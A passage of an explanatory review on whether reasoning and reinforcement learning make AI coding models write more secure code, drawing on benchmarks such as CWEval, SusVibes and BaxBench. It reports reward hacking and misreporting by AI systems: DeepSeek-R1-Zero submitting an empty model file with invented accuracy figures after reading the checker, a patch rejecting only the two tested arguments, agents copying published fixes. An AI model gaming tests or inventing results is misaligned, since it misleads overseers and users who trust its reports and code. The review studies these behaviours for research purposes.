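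The workflow also failed to help the other models. It raised o4-mini's conditional secure rate to 93.1%, but so many programs stopped working that the joint rate was 69.7%, below the 74.8% from a simple reminder. GPT-4o also did worse with the workflow than with a reminder, and o1 barely improved. Each task counts for about three percentage points, so the original gap between Sonnet and o4-mini is only two tasks.

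### Does the reasoning mention security?

If thinking makes code safer because the model considers security risks, those risks should appear in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer. *SecPI* reports how often they did for QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model whose training included rewards for passing tests. The researchers searched each trace for general security words, then for terms specific to the weakness that the task was designed to elicit. They compared an ordinary prompt, a general request for secure code, and a structured prompt that told the model to list possible CWE types, draft the code and revise it. They also fine-tuned the model on 1,327 examples of this structured reasoning and tested it with the ordinary prompt. The table gives the CWEval results in percent, with functional rates calculated from the other published figures.

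| Set-up | Any security word | Terms for the relevant weakness | Functional rate | Conditional secure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 45.5 | 14.5 | 84 | 57.5 |
| General security prompt | 67.7 | 21.7 | 82 | 66.1 |
| Structured security prompt | 99.8 | 39.5 | 78 | 77.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary prompt | 100.0 | 51.8 | 71 | 87.5 |

Under the ordinary prompt, more than half of the traces contained no security word, even though every task involves a security risk. The word list is broad and includes "validation" and "encode", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to attackers. On BaxBench, where tasks look more like real web services, 61.1% of traces contained a security word.

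Set-ups that produced more security reasoning also produced more secure code, but their prompts and fine-tuning could have changed the code directly as well as changing the reasoning. The functional rate also fell from 84% to 71%, which limited the rise in the joint rate to 14 points, from 48.2% to 62.2%.

The ordinary prompt also allows a fairer comparison between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, which learned to reason by imitation. The distilled model used security words in 55.1% of its CWEval traces and had a conditional secure rate of 63.4%, both higher than QwQ-32B's figures. The difference in secure rate is small for a benchmark of this size, but the comparison gives no sign that training with test rewards taught QwQ-32B to think about security more often than imitation taught the distilled model.

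Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *SecReason* because they compared traces produced under the same conditions. They ran six open reasoning models on 97 tasks from CWEval and 76 from SecCodeBench, another benchmark with functional and security tests. They then searched the traces for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab". The next table, calculated from their results, gives the percentage of working programs that were insecure, with and without such a word in the trace.

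| Model | CWEval, word present | CWEval, word absent | SecCodeBench, word present | SecCodeBench, word absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50 | 33 | 60 | 62 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 21 | 40 | 52 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 29 | 47 | 60 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 21 | 28 | 61 | 61 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 | 19 | 25 | 54 |
| Kimi-K3 | 16 | 20 | 29 | 58 |

In ten of the 12 comparisons, programs were less often insecure when the trace mentioned security. The link could be causal, but some tasks may have more obvious dangers, which would make a model more likely both to mention security and to write safe code. Some of the groups are also very small. On SecCodeBench, between 25% and 61% of the working programs whose trace mentioned security were still insecure.

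Thinking can help in individual cases. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) describes a task on which Qwen3-8B without thinking confused the algorithms the program had to support with the secure ones, and wrote insecure code. With thinking on, the same model distinguished between them and passed all the tests.

Han and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which they asked Qwen3.6 to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix chosen by the user. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that `#` and `?` make a prefix invalid, but its draft code checked only for slashes and empty strings. A prefix such as `evil.com#` passes that check and sends the request to the attacker's site, because the text after the `#` isn't part of the domain. The model reviewed the draft, concluded that it was sufficient and delivered it unchanged.

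The models usually had a chance to correct such mistakes before answering. Five of the six had already written more than 73% of the final code's lines, word for word, in drafts in the trace. On average, they wrote between about 200 and 6,000 more tokens of reasoning after finishing the draft closest to the final code.

In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between reasoning and code in small models. They gave 166 sections of public requirements documents to four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and asked for C++ functions, each preceded by a short explanation of the implementation. When the explanation mentioned a check, such as testing for an empty value, 66.5% of the functions contained no recognisable check. Telling the models to write secure code reduced this to 50.1%. In one example, a model explained how it would validate a web page and scan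 it for harmful content, then wrote a function containing only comments and `return true`.

Under the ordinary prompt, functions with a mention were still more likely to contain a check than the others (33.5% compared with 12.9%). DeepCoder 1.5B was the only one of the four models tuned for reasoning, and 37.6% of its functions with a mention contained a check, the same rate as for OpenCoder 1.5B.

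Mahmud and colleagues searched for text patterns rather than testing for vulnerabilities, and they accepted any check, even if it was not the one mentioned. They also analysed explanations that the prompt requested, not the reasoning that a model like DeepCoder writes by itself. The result is therefore a reason not to trust what a small model writes about its code, but the failure rate may be quite different for the long reasoning traces of larger models.

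### Knowing a rule and applying it

Patir and colleagues tested whether models lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it. They turned 456 secure-coding rules into 6,382 questions about what each rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, and how and when to apply it. The four models in the main comparison averaged at least 86% on every set of rules. Their knowledge scores exceeded the joint rates by an average of 48 points on CWEval and 73 points on BaxBench.

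These gaps overstate the problem. Choosing from a fixed set of answers is easier than writing a program, and the joint rate also drops when code fails for reasons unrelated to security. Asking for secure code is a more informative test, because the prompt mentions security without explaining how to avoid a particular flaw. In Patir and colleagues' tests on CWEval, such a prompt raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's conditional secure rate from 71.3% to 87.8% and its joint rate from 60.5% to 72.3%. Twenty tasks went from failing the security test to passing it, and six went from passing to failing. The model could evidently avoid many of these flaws already but didn't do so by default.

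The same prompt raised Qwen2.5-14B's conditional secure rate only from 59.8% to 63.0%, and its joint rate from 41.2% to 42.9%, a gain of two tasks. Codex-Mini reasons before answering and this Qwen model doesn't, so thinking may help a model act on a reminder. But Codex-Mini is also newer and much better at coding, which could explain the difference. On BaxBench, however, Qwen's conditional secure rate rose more than Codex-Mini's, by about 12 points compared with six, although Qwen produced only about 50 working applications.

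More deliberation about security can also break code. Patir and colleagues asked the models to criticise and rewrite their own programs. Codex-Mini's conditional secure rate on CWEval rose to 95.8%, but its functional rate fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. Its joint rate was 57.1%, slightly lower than with the ordinary prompt. On one encryption task, the model switched to a newer method that the program reading the data couldn't decrypt.

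In other cases, a model applied the right rule in the wrong way. A version of Qwen fine-tuned for security had to write a web response header containing text from a user. An attacker can insert line breaks into such text to add headers of their own. The model validated the text by checking that its characters were valid Unicode, but line breaks are valid Unicode, so the check doesn't prevent this attack.

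*Broken by Default* (2026) provides further evidence that models don't apply all their security knowledge when writing code. Asking for secure code improved results by only 4 percentage points on average, but five older models detected 70 of 89 flaws when reviewing their own output. Detection is a lenient test, since a model that flagged every program would have caught all 89. Still, the result suggests that a model's review of its finished code can reveal risks it failed to avoid while writing.

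Planning before writing code doesn't reliably have the same effect. In *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026), Datadog tested Sonnet 5, Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5, each in its usual coding agent. Each agent built a document-sharing website twice, once in its default mode and once in a mode that proposes a plan before writing any code. Datadog found no meaningful link between planning and security, though one application per setting is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

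With Composer 2.5, planning reduced the static analyser's findings from 29 to 2. But a separate code review using an AI model found that the planned version contained the most serious flaw in the experiment. If the site's owner forgot to set a secret key, the application silently used one written in its source code, and anyone who knew that key could log in as an administrator.

All six applications used parameterised queries but let any logged-in user open anyone else's documents. The request didn't specify who should have access. The planning sessions included questions about database libraries and website frameworks, but none about who should be allowed to read a document.

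## Do contest problems and weak tests teach insecure shortcuts?

The coding agents in Datadog's experiment overlooked the question of who may read what. That question never comes up in contest problems, because a contest program has no users. It reads text, prints an answer and exits. The problem statement guarantees the size and format of the input, and the program keeps no secrets and contacts no database or network. Contest problems supply much of the data for coding rewards, so a model can train extensively on programs that have nothing to protect.

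### What can go wrong in a contest program

SQL injection needs a database, cross-site scripting needs a browser, and missing authorisation needs at least two users with different rights. An ordinary contest program has none of these. Contest training can therefore change how often a model writes such flaws only if habits carry over from contest problems to other kinds of task.

Memory errors can occur in contest code. This C++ program belongs to a problem whose statement promises at most 200,000 numbers:

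```cpp
int a[200000];

int main() {
    int n;
    std::cin >> n;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) std::cin >> a[i];
    // ... compute and print the answer
}
```

The program is correct for every input that the problem statement allows. But given 300,000 numbers, it writes past the end of the array (CWE-787). In a service that reads uploaded files, an attacker might exploit that to take control. Checking `n` first would prevent the out-of-bounds write, but no test contains too many numbers, so programs with and without the check earn the same reward.

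Contest tests do penalise some weaknesses. Adding 200,000 numbers of up to a billion each can give 200 trillion, which doesn't fit in a 32-bit integer, and tests near the upper limits expose programs that overflow (CWE-190). Slow algorithms exceed the time limit, so contest training may also discourage code that an attacker could stall with a worst-case input. However, contest inputs stay within the stated limits, so a program doesn't need to reject one that is a thousand times too large. A web service that accepts such an input can run out of memory (CWE-400).

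*Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024) found several of these problems by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random or malformed inputs. The tasks included algorithms, cryptographic routines and LeetCode questions. Generated programs hung and crashed more often than human-written ones and contained few defensive checks. The study predates most reasoning models and doesn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

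One kind of injection can also appear in contest code. If a problem supplies an arithmetic expression as text and asks for its value, `print(eval(input()))` solves it in one line of Python and earns full reward. This is harmless in a contest, but `eval` runs any code it receives, so the same line in an online calculator would let a visitor run commands on the server.

### The SecureCodeRL pilot

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, tried to reward security on contest-style problems from APPS+. They fine-tuned a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct, then trained it with PPO, weighting functionality at 0.6 and security at 0.4. The security score came from Bandit, a static analyser for Python that looks for risky constructs such as `eval`, unsafe shell commands and weak cryptography. Small models rarely solve these problems, so the functional score gave partial credit for programs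 that parsed, ran or printed something.

The fine-tuned model and three PPO versions each wrote programs for 20 problems. Bandit flagged none of the 80 programs, so every one received the full security score. If every program written during training also received the full score, the security reward had no effect, because it couldn't make one program more likely than another, and the training was in practice test-only RL with partial credit.

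The clean scans are weak evidence that the code was secure. Only 29 of the 80 programs were valid Python, and Bandit skips files it can't parse. Only one program passed any test. Even on valid code, Bandit can miss an absent safeguard. *SPLASH* (2026), which develops another way of finding insecure code, explains that static analysers are good at spotting dangerous code, but that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

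In Sijwali and Saha's larger benchmark of untrained models, the scan flagged 3.7% of programs from a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.3% from StarCoder2-7B. Only 20% of StarCoder2's programs were valid Python, compared with 83% of DeepSeek's, which probably explains part of the difference. The DeepSeek model had the most findings, but 96.3% of its programs were still clean, which makes the factor S(1 − S) in the selection formula about a seventh of its maximum. Selection for or against the flagged constructs would therefore be slow even for this model.

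### Do contest habits carry over?

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on contest problems alone and then measured the security of its application code. The closest evidence is about speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) examined models trained with ordinary correctness rewards on competitive programming. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 43.5% of problems, but only 7.7% when its solutions also had to meet a strict speed requirement. For CWM 32B, the figures were 69.8% and 13.7%. The gap was at least as wide on software-engineering tasks.

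This shows that a quality missing from the reward can lag in both settings, but not that contest training caused the lag in software engineering. A model without that training might write equally slow code.

Cheating seems to carry over between tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could earn reward by cheating, then gave them LeetCode problems. Up to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests cheated, with the highest rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the cheating transferred to contest-style problems, so the result doesn't show whether habits learned on such problems carry over to other code. Deliberately gaming a test is also different from forgetting to validate input.

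*DRIVE* (2025), a study of how to choose contest problems for training, reports that a model's accuracy on one hard problem rose from 12% to 36.7% when it was trained on that problem and three others together. The paper attributes the gain to transfer from the other three, but the model may have learned the hard problem directly.

Comparing DeepCoder-14B with the model it started from would also help here, because DeepCoder was trained largely on contest-type problems. If its code for databases and web pages became less secure, contest habits would be a plausible cause. If only the functional rate rose, the carry-over of those habits would look less important.

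### How a shortcut passes the tests

Repository tasks involve files, databases and users, but their tests may cover only part of what the code should do. According to the shortcut hypothesis, RL that rewards only passing these tests teaches models to drop checks, hide errors or handle only the tested inputs, and some of these shortcuts create vulnerabilities.

Programmers have complained most about hidden errors. Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that reinforcement learning seemed to have left models "mortally terrified of exceptions", the signals a program raises when something goes wrong. The essay *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing* blames training that penalises crashes and failed tests. Its example is a function that returns 0 when a database query fails. The program keeps running, but nobody can tell whether 0 is the real value, which could be disastrous if the number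 is a price.

Such code can also be insecure. Consider a function that checks whether a website has blocked a user:

```python
def is_blocked(conn, user_id):
    try:
        row = conn.execute(
            "SELECT blocked FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,)
        ).fetchone()
        return bool(row[0])
    except Exception:
        return False
```

Suppose a function checks whether a user is blocked, and a test expects `False` for a user who doesn't exist. The query finds no row, so `row[0]` raises an exception. The function catches it and returns `False`, and the test passes. Without the `try` block, the function would crash and the model would lose the reward. But the function also returns `False` when the database is overloaded, which lets blocked users back in. Security engineers call this failing open (CWE-636).

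Catching the exception isn't insecure in itself. If the function returned `True` after an error, it might lock out legitimate users, but it wouldn't admit anyone it shouldn't. Training a model to avoid crashes could also lead it to check array bounds and handle malformed input, which would prevent vulnerabilities. So even if Karpathy and the essay are right about how training affects exception handling, it could make code either more or less secure. Neither measured how often models wrote this kind of exception handling before and after reinforcement learning.

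Special-casing the tested inputs is more clearly dangerous when the feature exists for security. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write wrong patches that would still pass the tests of SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of repository tasks. The model succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks. One of these tasks was to implement an option called `--untrusted-args`, which should protect a program from dangerous arguments. The model's patch rejected only the two arguments in the tests.

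An attack of this kind shows what the tests allow but doesn't show what models normally do. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by five leading models on another benchmark, DeepSWE, and confirmed only 12 as wrong. That is a lower bound, because Rajan counted a patch only if it failed a stated requirement and several model reviewers agreed.

### Cheating without insecurity, and the reverse

Agents sometimes cheat without writing insecure code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its model, describes agents in training that downloaded a project's published fix instead of working out their own. One task was to correct a misleading error message in Astropy, a library for astronomers. Copying the patch was cheating, but the patch should be as secure as the maintainers' own code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) says this type of cheating lies in how an agent obtained its patch, and distinguishes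 it from ordinary wrong patches that pass incomplete tests.

Agents also write insecure code without cheating. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran GPT-4o-mini in seven agent frameworks on Python tasks, some of which asked the agent to fix known vulnerabilities. In 170 of 1,030 runs, they confirmed that the code passed the functional checks but kept or introduced a vulnerability. About 48% of these cases lacked a necessary safeguard, 31% introduced a new flaw, and 21% contained a safeguard that was too weak. In one case, the agent was asked to fix code that ran a shell command built from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed.

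Nothing suggests that this agent was trying to fool the tests. The experiment didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether training on tests makes such failures more common. It does show that counting only cases of cheating would miss a lot of insecure code.

Training may well affect how often models cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave agents multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

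V3 and R1-Zero share a pretrained model, but V3 was fine-tuned on examples that R1-Zero never received, so Thaman describes the comparison as observational. Reinforcement learning doesn't make shortcuts inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none on the standard tasks. Closing loopholes also cut the rate of shortcuts across models by 88%. The benchmark doesn't measure vulnerabilities, but DeepSeek has published both models, so researchers could run them on CWEval to see whether the one that takes more shortcuts also writes less secure code.

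### When tests accept wrong patches

Rajan also checked how often wrong patches had entered real training data. SWE-smith creates tasks by inserting bugs into working repositories. Its developers fine-tuned a coding model on 5,016 records of agents solving such tasks, and released the records. They kept a record only if its patch passed the tests. The tests determined what the model learned from, as they do in reinforcement learning, although here the model learned by imitation.

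For patches that differed from the reference fix, a language model wrote a script that ran both versions on the same inputs. If the two versions behaved differently on an input described in the bug report, the same model judged whether that difference made the patch wrong. Rajan repeated the procedure on training data from R2E-Gym, which takes its tasks from real changes to open-source projects.

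| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 873 | 485 |
| Different result on an input that the bug report describes | 169 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 (6.9%) | 26 (5.4%) |

Nobody checked these verdicts by hand. On SWE-smith, a second model's review put the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on whether both reviews had to agree. In a newer collection from NVIDIA, the same kind of audit found 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded attempts (2.3%).

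Some of the wrong fixes weakened security. One patch to a login service left out the checks that a request used an encrypted connection and an acceptable type of signature. Another sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website even when the programmer had turned that behaviour off. Others were unrelated to security, such as a patch that looked up the answers for the tests' random numbers in a table. Rajan doesn't report how many weakened security, so the 6.9% is not a vulnerability rate. It could also exclude vulnerabilities that the bug report doesn't mention or that the reference fix shares.

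Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found many more wrong patches when they audited SWE-Gym, another collection of repository tasks. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches by Qwen3.5-9B, 26.1% were wrong. Zhang and colleagues counted only regressions, where a patch breaks something that worked before, while Rajan counted failures on behaviour that the bug report describes.

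Regressions can remove safeguards. If an agent deletes a permission check while fixing something else, the patch still earns full reward unless a test covers that check. Scale AI's *Agentic Rubrics* also found passing patches that hid the symptom of a bug without fixing its cause. In 54% of cases where tests accepted a patch but a list of grading criteria scored it low, the disagreement involved a substantive problem of this kind or an untested edge case.

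According to the selection formula, accepting wrong patches should teach a model to write more of them only if deleting the permission check makes a patch more likely to pass.

Zhang and colleagues' training runs are a partial test of the shortcut hypothesis. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, rewarding only patches that passed all the tests. Separately, they wrote 493 extra tests that exposed known regressions on 143 of the 512 training tasks. On those tasks, the extra tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the ordinary tests. This share stayed roughly constant throughout training, whereas the simplest version of the hypothesis predicts that it would rise.

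However, the extra tests came from mistakes the model made before training, so they could miss shortcuts it learned later. Each run also lasted only 80 steps, compared with more than 10,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Adding the extra tests to the reward made little difference. In the two runs the researchers could compare, the model trained with the extra tests passed them 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the model trained without them. The tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample, which may be too few to change the model's behavior.

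### When tests reject correct patches

The opposite error, a test that rejects a correct fix, was more common. Zhang and colleagues found it in 1,091 (55%) of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks they judged. They confirmed each error by having a model write an alternative fix that followed the bug report and then running the tests on it. In one task, the bug report called for a warning about an outdated feature in the data library pandas. The hidden test required the exact wording of the original fix, so equally good patches with different wording earned no reward.

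A similar test could remove the reward for a safeguard. Suppose a bug report says that a program should refuse dangerous file names. One agent raises a `ValueError`, but the hidden test requires a special exception that the report never mentions. The safe patch fails and earns nothing, the same as a patch with no check at all, so the reward doesn't favour the safe one. If another attempt happens to use the right exception, the reward reinforces that particular way of refusing the file name.

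These errors affect GRPO only if some attempts at a task pass and others fail. In one of Zhang and colleagues' training sets, 57 flawed tasks that the untrained model never solved supplied 0.9% of the groups from which the model could learn. Another 85 flawed tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5%. Dropping unsolved tasks, a common way to clean training data, therefore removes few of the errors that affect training.

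A test that rejects correct fixes can also promote security by accident. About half of the errors involved behaviour that the bug report didn't request. For example, if maintainers fixed a bug and added a permission check in the same change, their test might require both. An agent that reads only the report can't know this, so the test is faulty under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But the test also rewards a safeguard that nobody asked for, which most tests don't do. Their audit either adds the missing requirement to the report or removes the task, and only 184 tasks passed after a repair. Removing tasks makes the reward fairer, but it could also take away some of the few tests that favour secure code.

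Zhang and colleagues didn't measure security, but they found that models trained on audited tasks solved 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points more of the problems on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to connect shortcuts learned from tests with vulnerability rates, or to measure exception handling, input validation or the mix of CWE types before and after test-only RL. This gap is typical of research on code quality. Of the 628 studies Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they aimed to improve.

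Even without reinforcement learning, estimates of how carefully models handle bad input differ. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) rated 43.1% of generated code as less robust than human code, often because it lacked checks for empty values or out-of-range numbers. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review, cites a study in which generated code was at least as robust as human code in 94.2% of cases. The cited study suggests models pick up styles of input checking from their training code. A model's habits after reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence of what that training changed unless the same model was also measured beforehand.

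Researchers could make that comparison with Zhang and colleagues' training sets by running Qwen3.5-9B on CWEval before training, after training on the ordinary tests, and after training on stricter ones. They could also count how often each version deletes an existing check or catches an error and returns a value that grants access. If weak tests teach insecure shortcuts, the model trained on the ordinary tests should do these things more often than the model trained on the stricter ones, and its conditional secure rate should be lower. The stricter tests would have to catch far more than a quarter of the wrong patches, or the difference between the two trained models might be too small to detect.

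## Do agents that pass more tests also write more secure code?

Until someone runs that kind of before-and-after experiment, successive generations of coding agents offer indirect evidence. Newer agents pass far more tests than older ones, probably in part because of reinforcement learning on repository tasks. The share of their working code that is vulnerable should grow if such training teaches models to drop safeguards, and shrink if models that program better also program more safely.

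### Feature requests that once went wrong

SusVibes is a useful benchmark for this comparison because several groups have run different agents on it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it for *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* from Python projects in which a programmer had added a feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want to an agent and accepting its code with little review. The first version had 200 tasks, and the version presented at ICML 2026 has 186.

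The researchers started with more than 20,000 recorded fixes and discarded those that hadn't changed the project's tests. For each task, they went back to the code just before the fix and had an agent delete the feature. A second agent wrote a feature request based on the deleted code, and a third checked that the request covered everything the fixed version does. The tests that came with the fix became the security tests, and the project's earlier tests became the functional tests. People reviewed every security test and revised those that depended too closely on the original programmers' solution.

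The agent receives a codebase that averages 236,000 lines and the request, which describes what the feature should do but contains nothing about security. In one task, the agent has to write the function that Django, a popular web framework, uses to compare a typed password with the stored one. Some accounts have no usable password. The secure version still performs a dummy calculation for them, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version skipped the calculation and returned the correct result immediately. It passed the functional tests, but the faster response lets an attacker work out which usernames exist.

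A task entered SusVibes only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. The programmers who first wrote these features would therefore score 100% for functionality and 0% for security, so a low security score doesn't show that agents are less careful than people. The rule also excludes flaws that the functional tests would have caught in the original code. SusVibes therefore mostly measures safeguards that functional tests don't check, and for these safeguards, the selection formula predicts no change in how often working code is secure.

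### More working code, about as often vulnerable

Zhao and colleagues' security score is the percentage of solutions that both work and are secure. They tested four models in three agent programs, the software that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, the paper on the FALCON system, applies the benchmark's acceptance rules to four models from 2026. The table shows its results for agents without FALCON's feedback. All figures are percentages, and every row except the first averages three agent programs.

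| Model | Functional | Joint | Conditional secure | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent only | 57.0 | 11.8 | 21 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.0 | 6.1 | 36 | 10.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 | 7.7 | 24 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.8 | 10.1 | 25 | 30.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.5 | 9.8 | 19 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.1 | 12.4 | 28 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.5 | 19.0 | 30 | 43.5 |
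| GPT-5.4 | 68.8 | 20.3 | 29 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9 | 20.8 | 25 | 61.1 |

The functional rate varies almost fivefold across these models, and the joint rate more than threefold. The conditional secure rate doesn't track the functional rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest conditional secure rate although it solves the fewest tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solves the most, is in the middle. A user who takes an agent's first answer is about twice as likely to get working, secure code from the larger 2026 models as from Claude 4 Sonnet. But because those models produce more working code overall, they also produce more working code that contains a vulnerability.

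The two groups of models aren't perfectly comparable. The third agent program was OpenHands in the earlier tests and OpenCode in the later ones. In the earlier tests, Zhao and colleagues also gave every agent a general reminder to consider security, which would favour the older models if the later tests left it out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate may also reflect which tasks it solved. To check, Zhao and colleagues compared the models on only the tasks that all four solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro still wrote secure code most often, on 30.4% of these tasks, followed by Kimi K2 at 22.0%, Gemini 3 Pro at 21.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet at 18.3%. They conclude that current "reasoning-oriented post-training" improves functionality much more than security.

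That conclusion rests on very few tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24 to 37 tasks in each agent program, and the shared set can't be larger than that. In SWE-agent, the order of the two Gemini models was reversed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.4% on the shared tasks, about 1.3 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. In a set this small, 36.4% must be 4 of 11, 8 of 22 or 12 of 33, so Gemini 3 Pro led by one to three tasks. The two models also differ in more than their post-training.

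### One model in different agent programs

The FALCON experiments show how much these rates can change without any training. GPT-5.4 solved 101 of the 186 tasks in SWE-agent, 33 of them securely, and 173 in OpenCode, 53 of them securely. The functional rate rose from 54% to 93% and the joint rate from 18% to 28%, while the conditional secure rate barely changed, from 33% to 31%. SWE-agent stopped after 30 minutes or 200 calls to the model, whereas OpenCode allowed an hour and set no limit on calls, so GPT-5.4 may simply have had time to finish more tasks.

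As in the comparison across models, the amount of working code rose a lot while the share of it that was secure changed little. Reinforcement learning can't be the cause here, because the model is the same throughout. Of the 72 additional working solutions, 20 (28%) were secure, which suggests that the tasks GPT-5.4 solved only in OpenCode weren't much harder to solve securely.

The agent program can also affect the conditional rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote secure code for 47 of the 162 tasks it solved in SWE-agent (29%) and 36 of the 171 it solved in OpenCode (21%). Some of this difference may be chance, but a difference of eight points between two models in the table is no larger than the difference between these two programs running the same model.

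Changing the instructions had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent which type of weakness each task was designed to elicit. Its joint rate rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, and its functional rate fell from 57.0% to 55.4%, so 73% of the working solutions were still vulnerable. In another run, the model first chose the relevant weaknesses from a list. Its joint rate was 14.5%, but its functional rate fell to 50.0%, as some solutions that had been both working and secure stopped working.

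Showing agents a successful attack on their own code helped about as much. FALCON's feedback raised the joint rate by three to five points for each of the four 2026 models, with a small gain in functionality.

### Thirteen models in October 2026

Kadam's re-evaluation tests a wider range of models under the same rules. It includes three closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon), seven leading open models and three smaller open ones. Kadam measured coding ability on recent programming contests and security on CWEval and BaxBench. Each model gave one answer per task, with no special technique to improve it.

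| Group | Contest problems solved | Joint rate, CWEval | Joint rate, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 67–70% | 73–75% | 56–59% |
| Leading open models | 41–62% | 57–69% | 40–52% |
| Smaller open models | 22–28% | 45–49% | 26–33% |

Across the thirteen models, the contest score had a correlation of 0.95 with the joint rate on CWEval and 0.97 with that on BaxBench. Kadam concludes that stronger models write safer code by default. But a joint rate also rises when a model simply writes more working programs, so the correlations are weak evidence that stronger models are better at avoiding vulnerabilities.

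The closed models' lead over the smaller models on CWEval is probably too large to come only from passing more functional tests, so their working code is probably also more secure. At least 73% of the closed models' programs both work and are secure, so at least 73% of their working programs must be secure. At most 49% of the smaller models' programs meet both conditions. If their working programs were secure as often as the closed models', they would have passed at most 68% of the functional tests. That would be a poor result on tasks that Peng and colleagues deliberately made easy, and QwQ-32B, an older model of similar size, passed more than 80% of them.

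Kadam's static analysis found a similar pattern, with stronger models having fewer security findings per thousand lines of code (a correlation of −0.97). Bhatt and colleagues' 2023 CyberSecEval study found the opposite with static rules, but the two studies used different tasks and rules, so they don't show that the relationship has reversed. Findings per thousand lines can also fall because programs get longer, even if they contain just as many flaws.

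Results on SusVibes were less favourable. Each closed or leading open model wrote vulnerable code that passed the functional tests on 38 to 44% of tasks. Security scores again rose with ability, and their correlation with scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of repository tasks, was 0.97.

With a gap of this size, the share of working code that is secure can still vary widely. Suppose a model's solutions work but are vulnerable on 40% of all tasks. If it solves 50% of the tasks, only a fifth of its working code is secure, compared with half if it solves 80%. If the gap really stays constant as agents improve, their working code is becoming more secure. In the FALCON results, however, the gap grew from 32 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 61 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

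### Beyond Python

*SecureVibeBench* (2025) extends this kind of test to C and C++, where memory errors are a major risk. Agents have to edit several files in a real open-source project to meet a programming requirement. The benchmark puts them in the situation where a human developer originally introduced a vulnerability, whereas SusVibes works backwards from the later fix. According to Kadam, even the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure.

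*Last Secure Code Benchmark* covers seven languages and newer agents. Each of its 150 vulnerabilities is the basis for three tasks, one with a function missing, one with a file missing and one with a larger part of the project missing, for 450 tasks in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results, reported earlier, look less unusual beside those of the other agents. The table shows four of the six agents tested. For the last column, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt asking for secure code.

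| Model | Functional rate | Joint rate | Conditional secure rate | Conditional secure rate, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 25% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about 15 percentage points fewer tasks than Qwen3.8-Max or GLM-5.3, yet its working code was secure just as often. The models differed much more after the reminder. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working code that was secure almost doubled, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's barely changed. Two models can therefore write secure code at the same rate by default and still differ greatly in how securely they can program.

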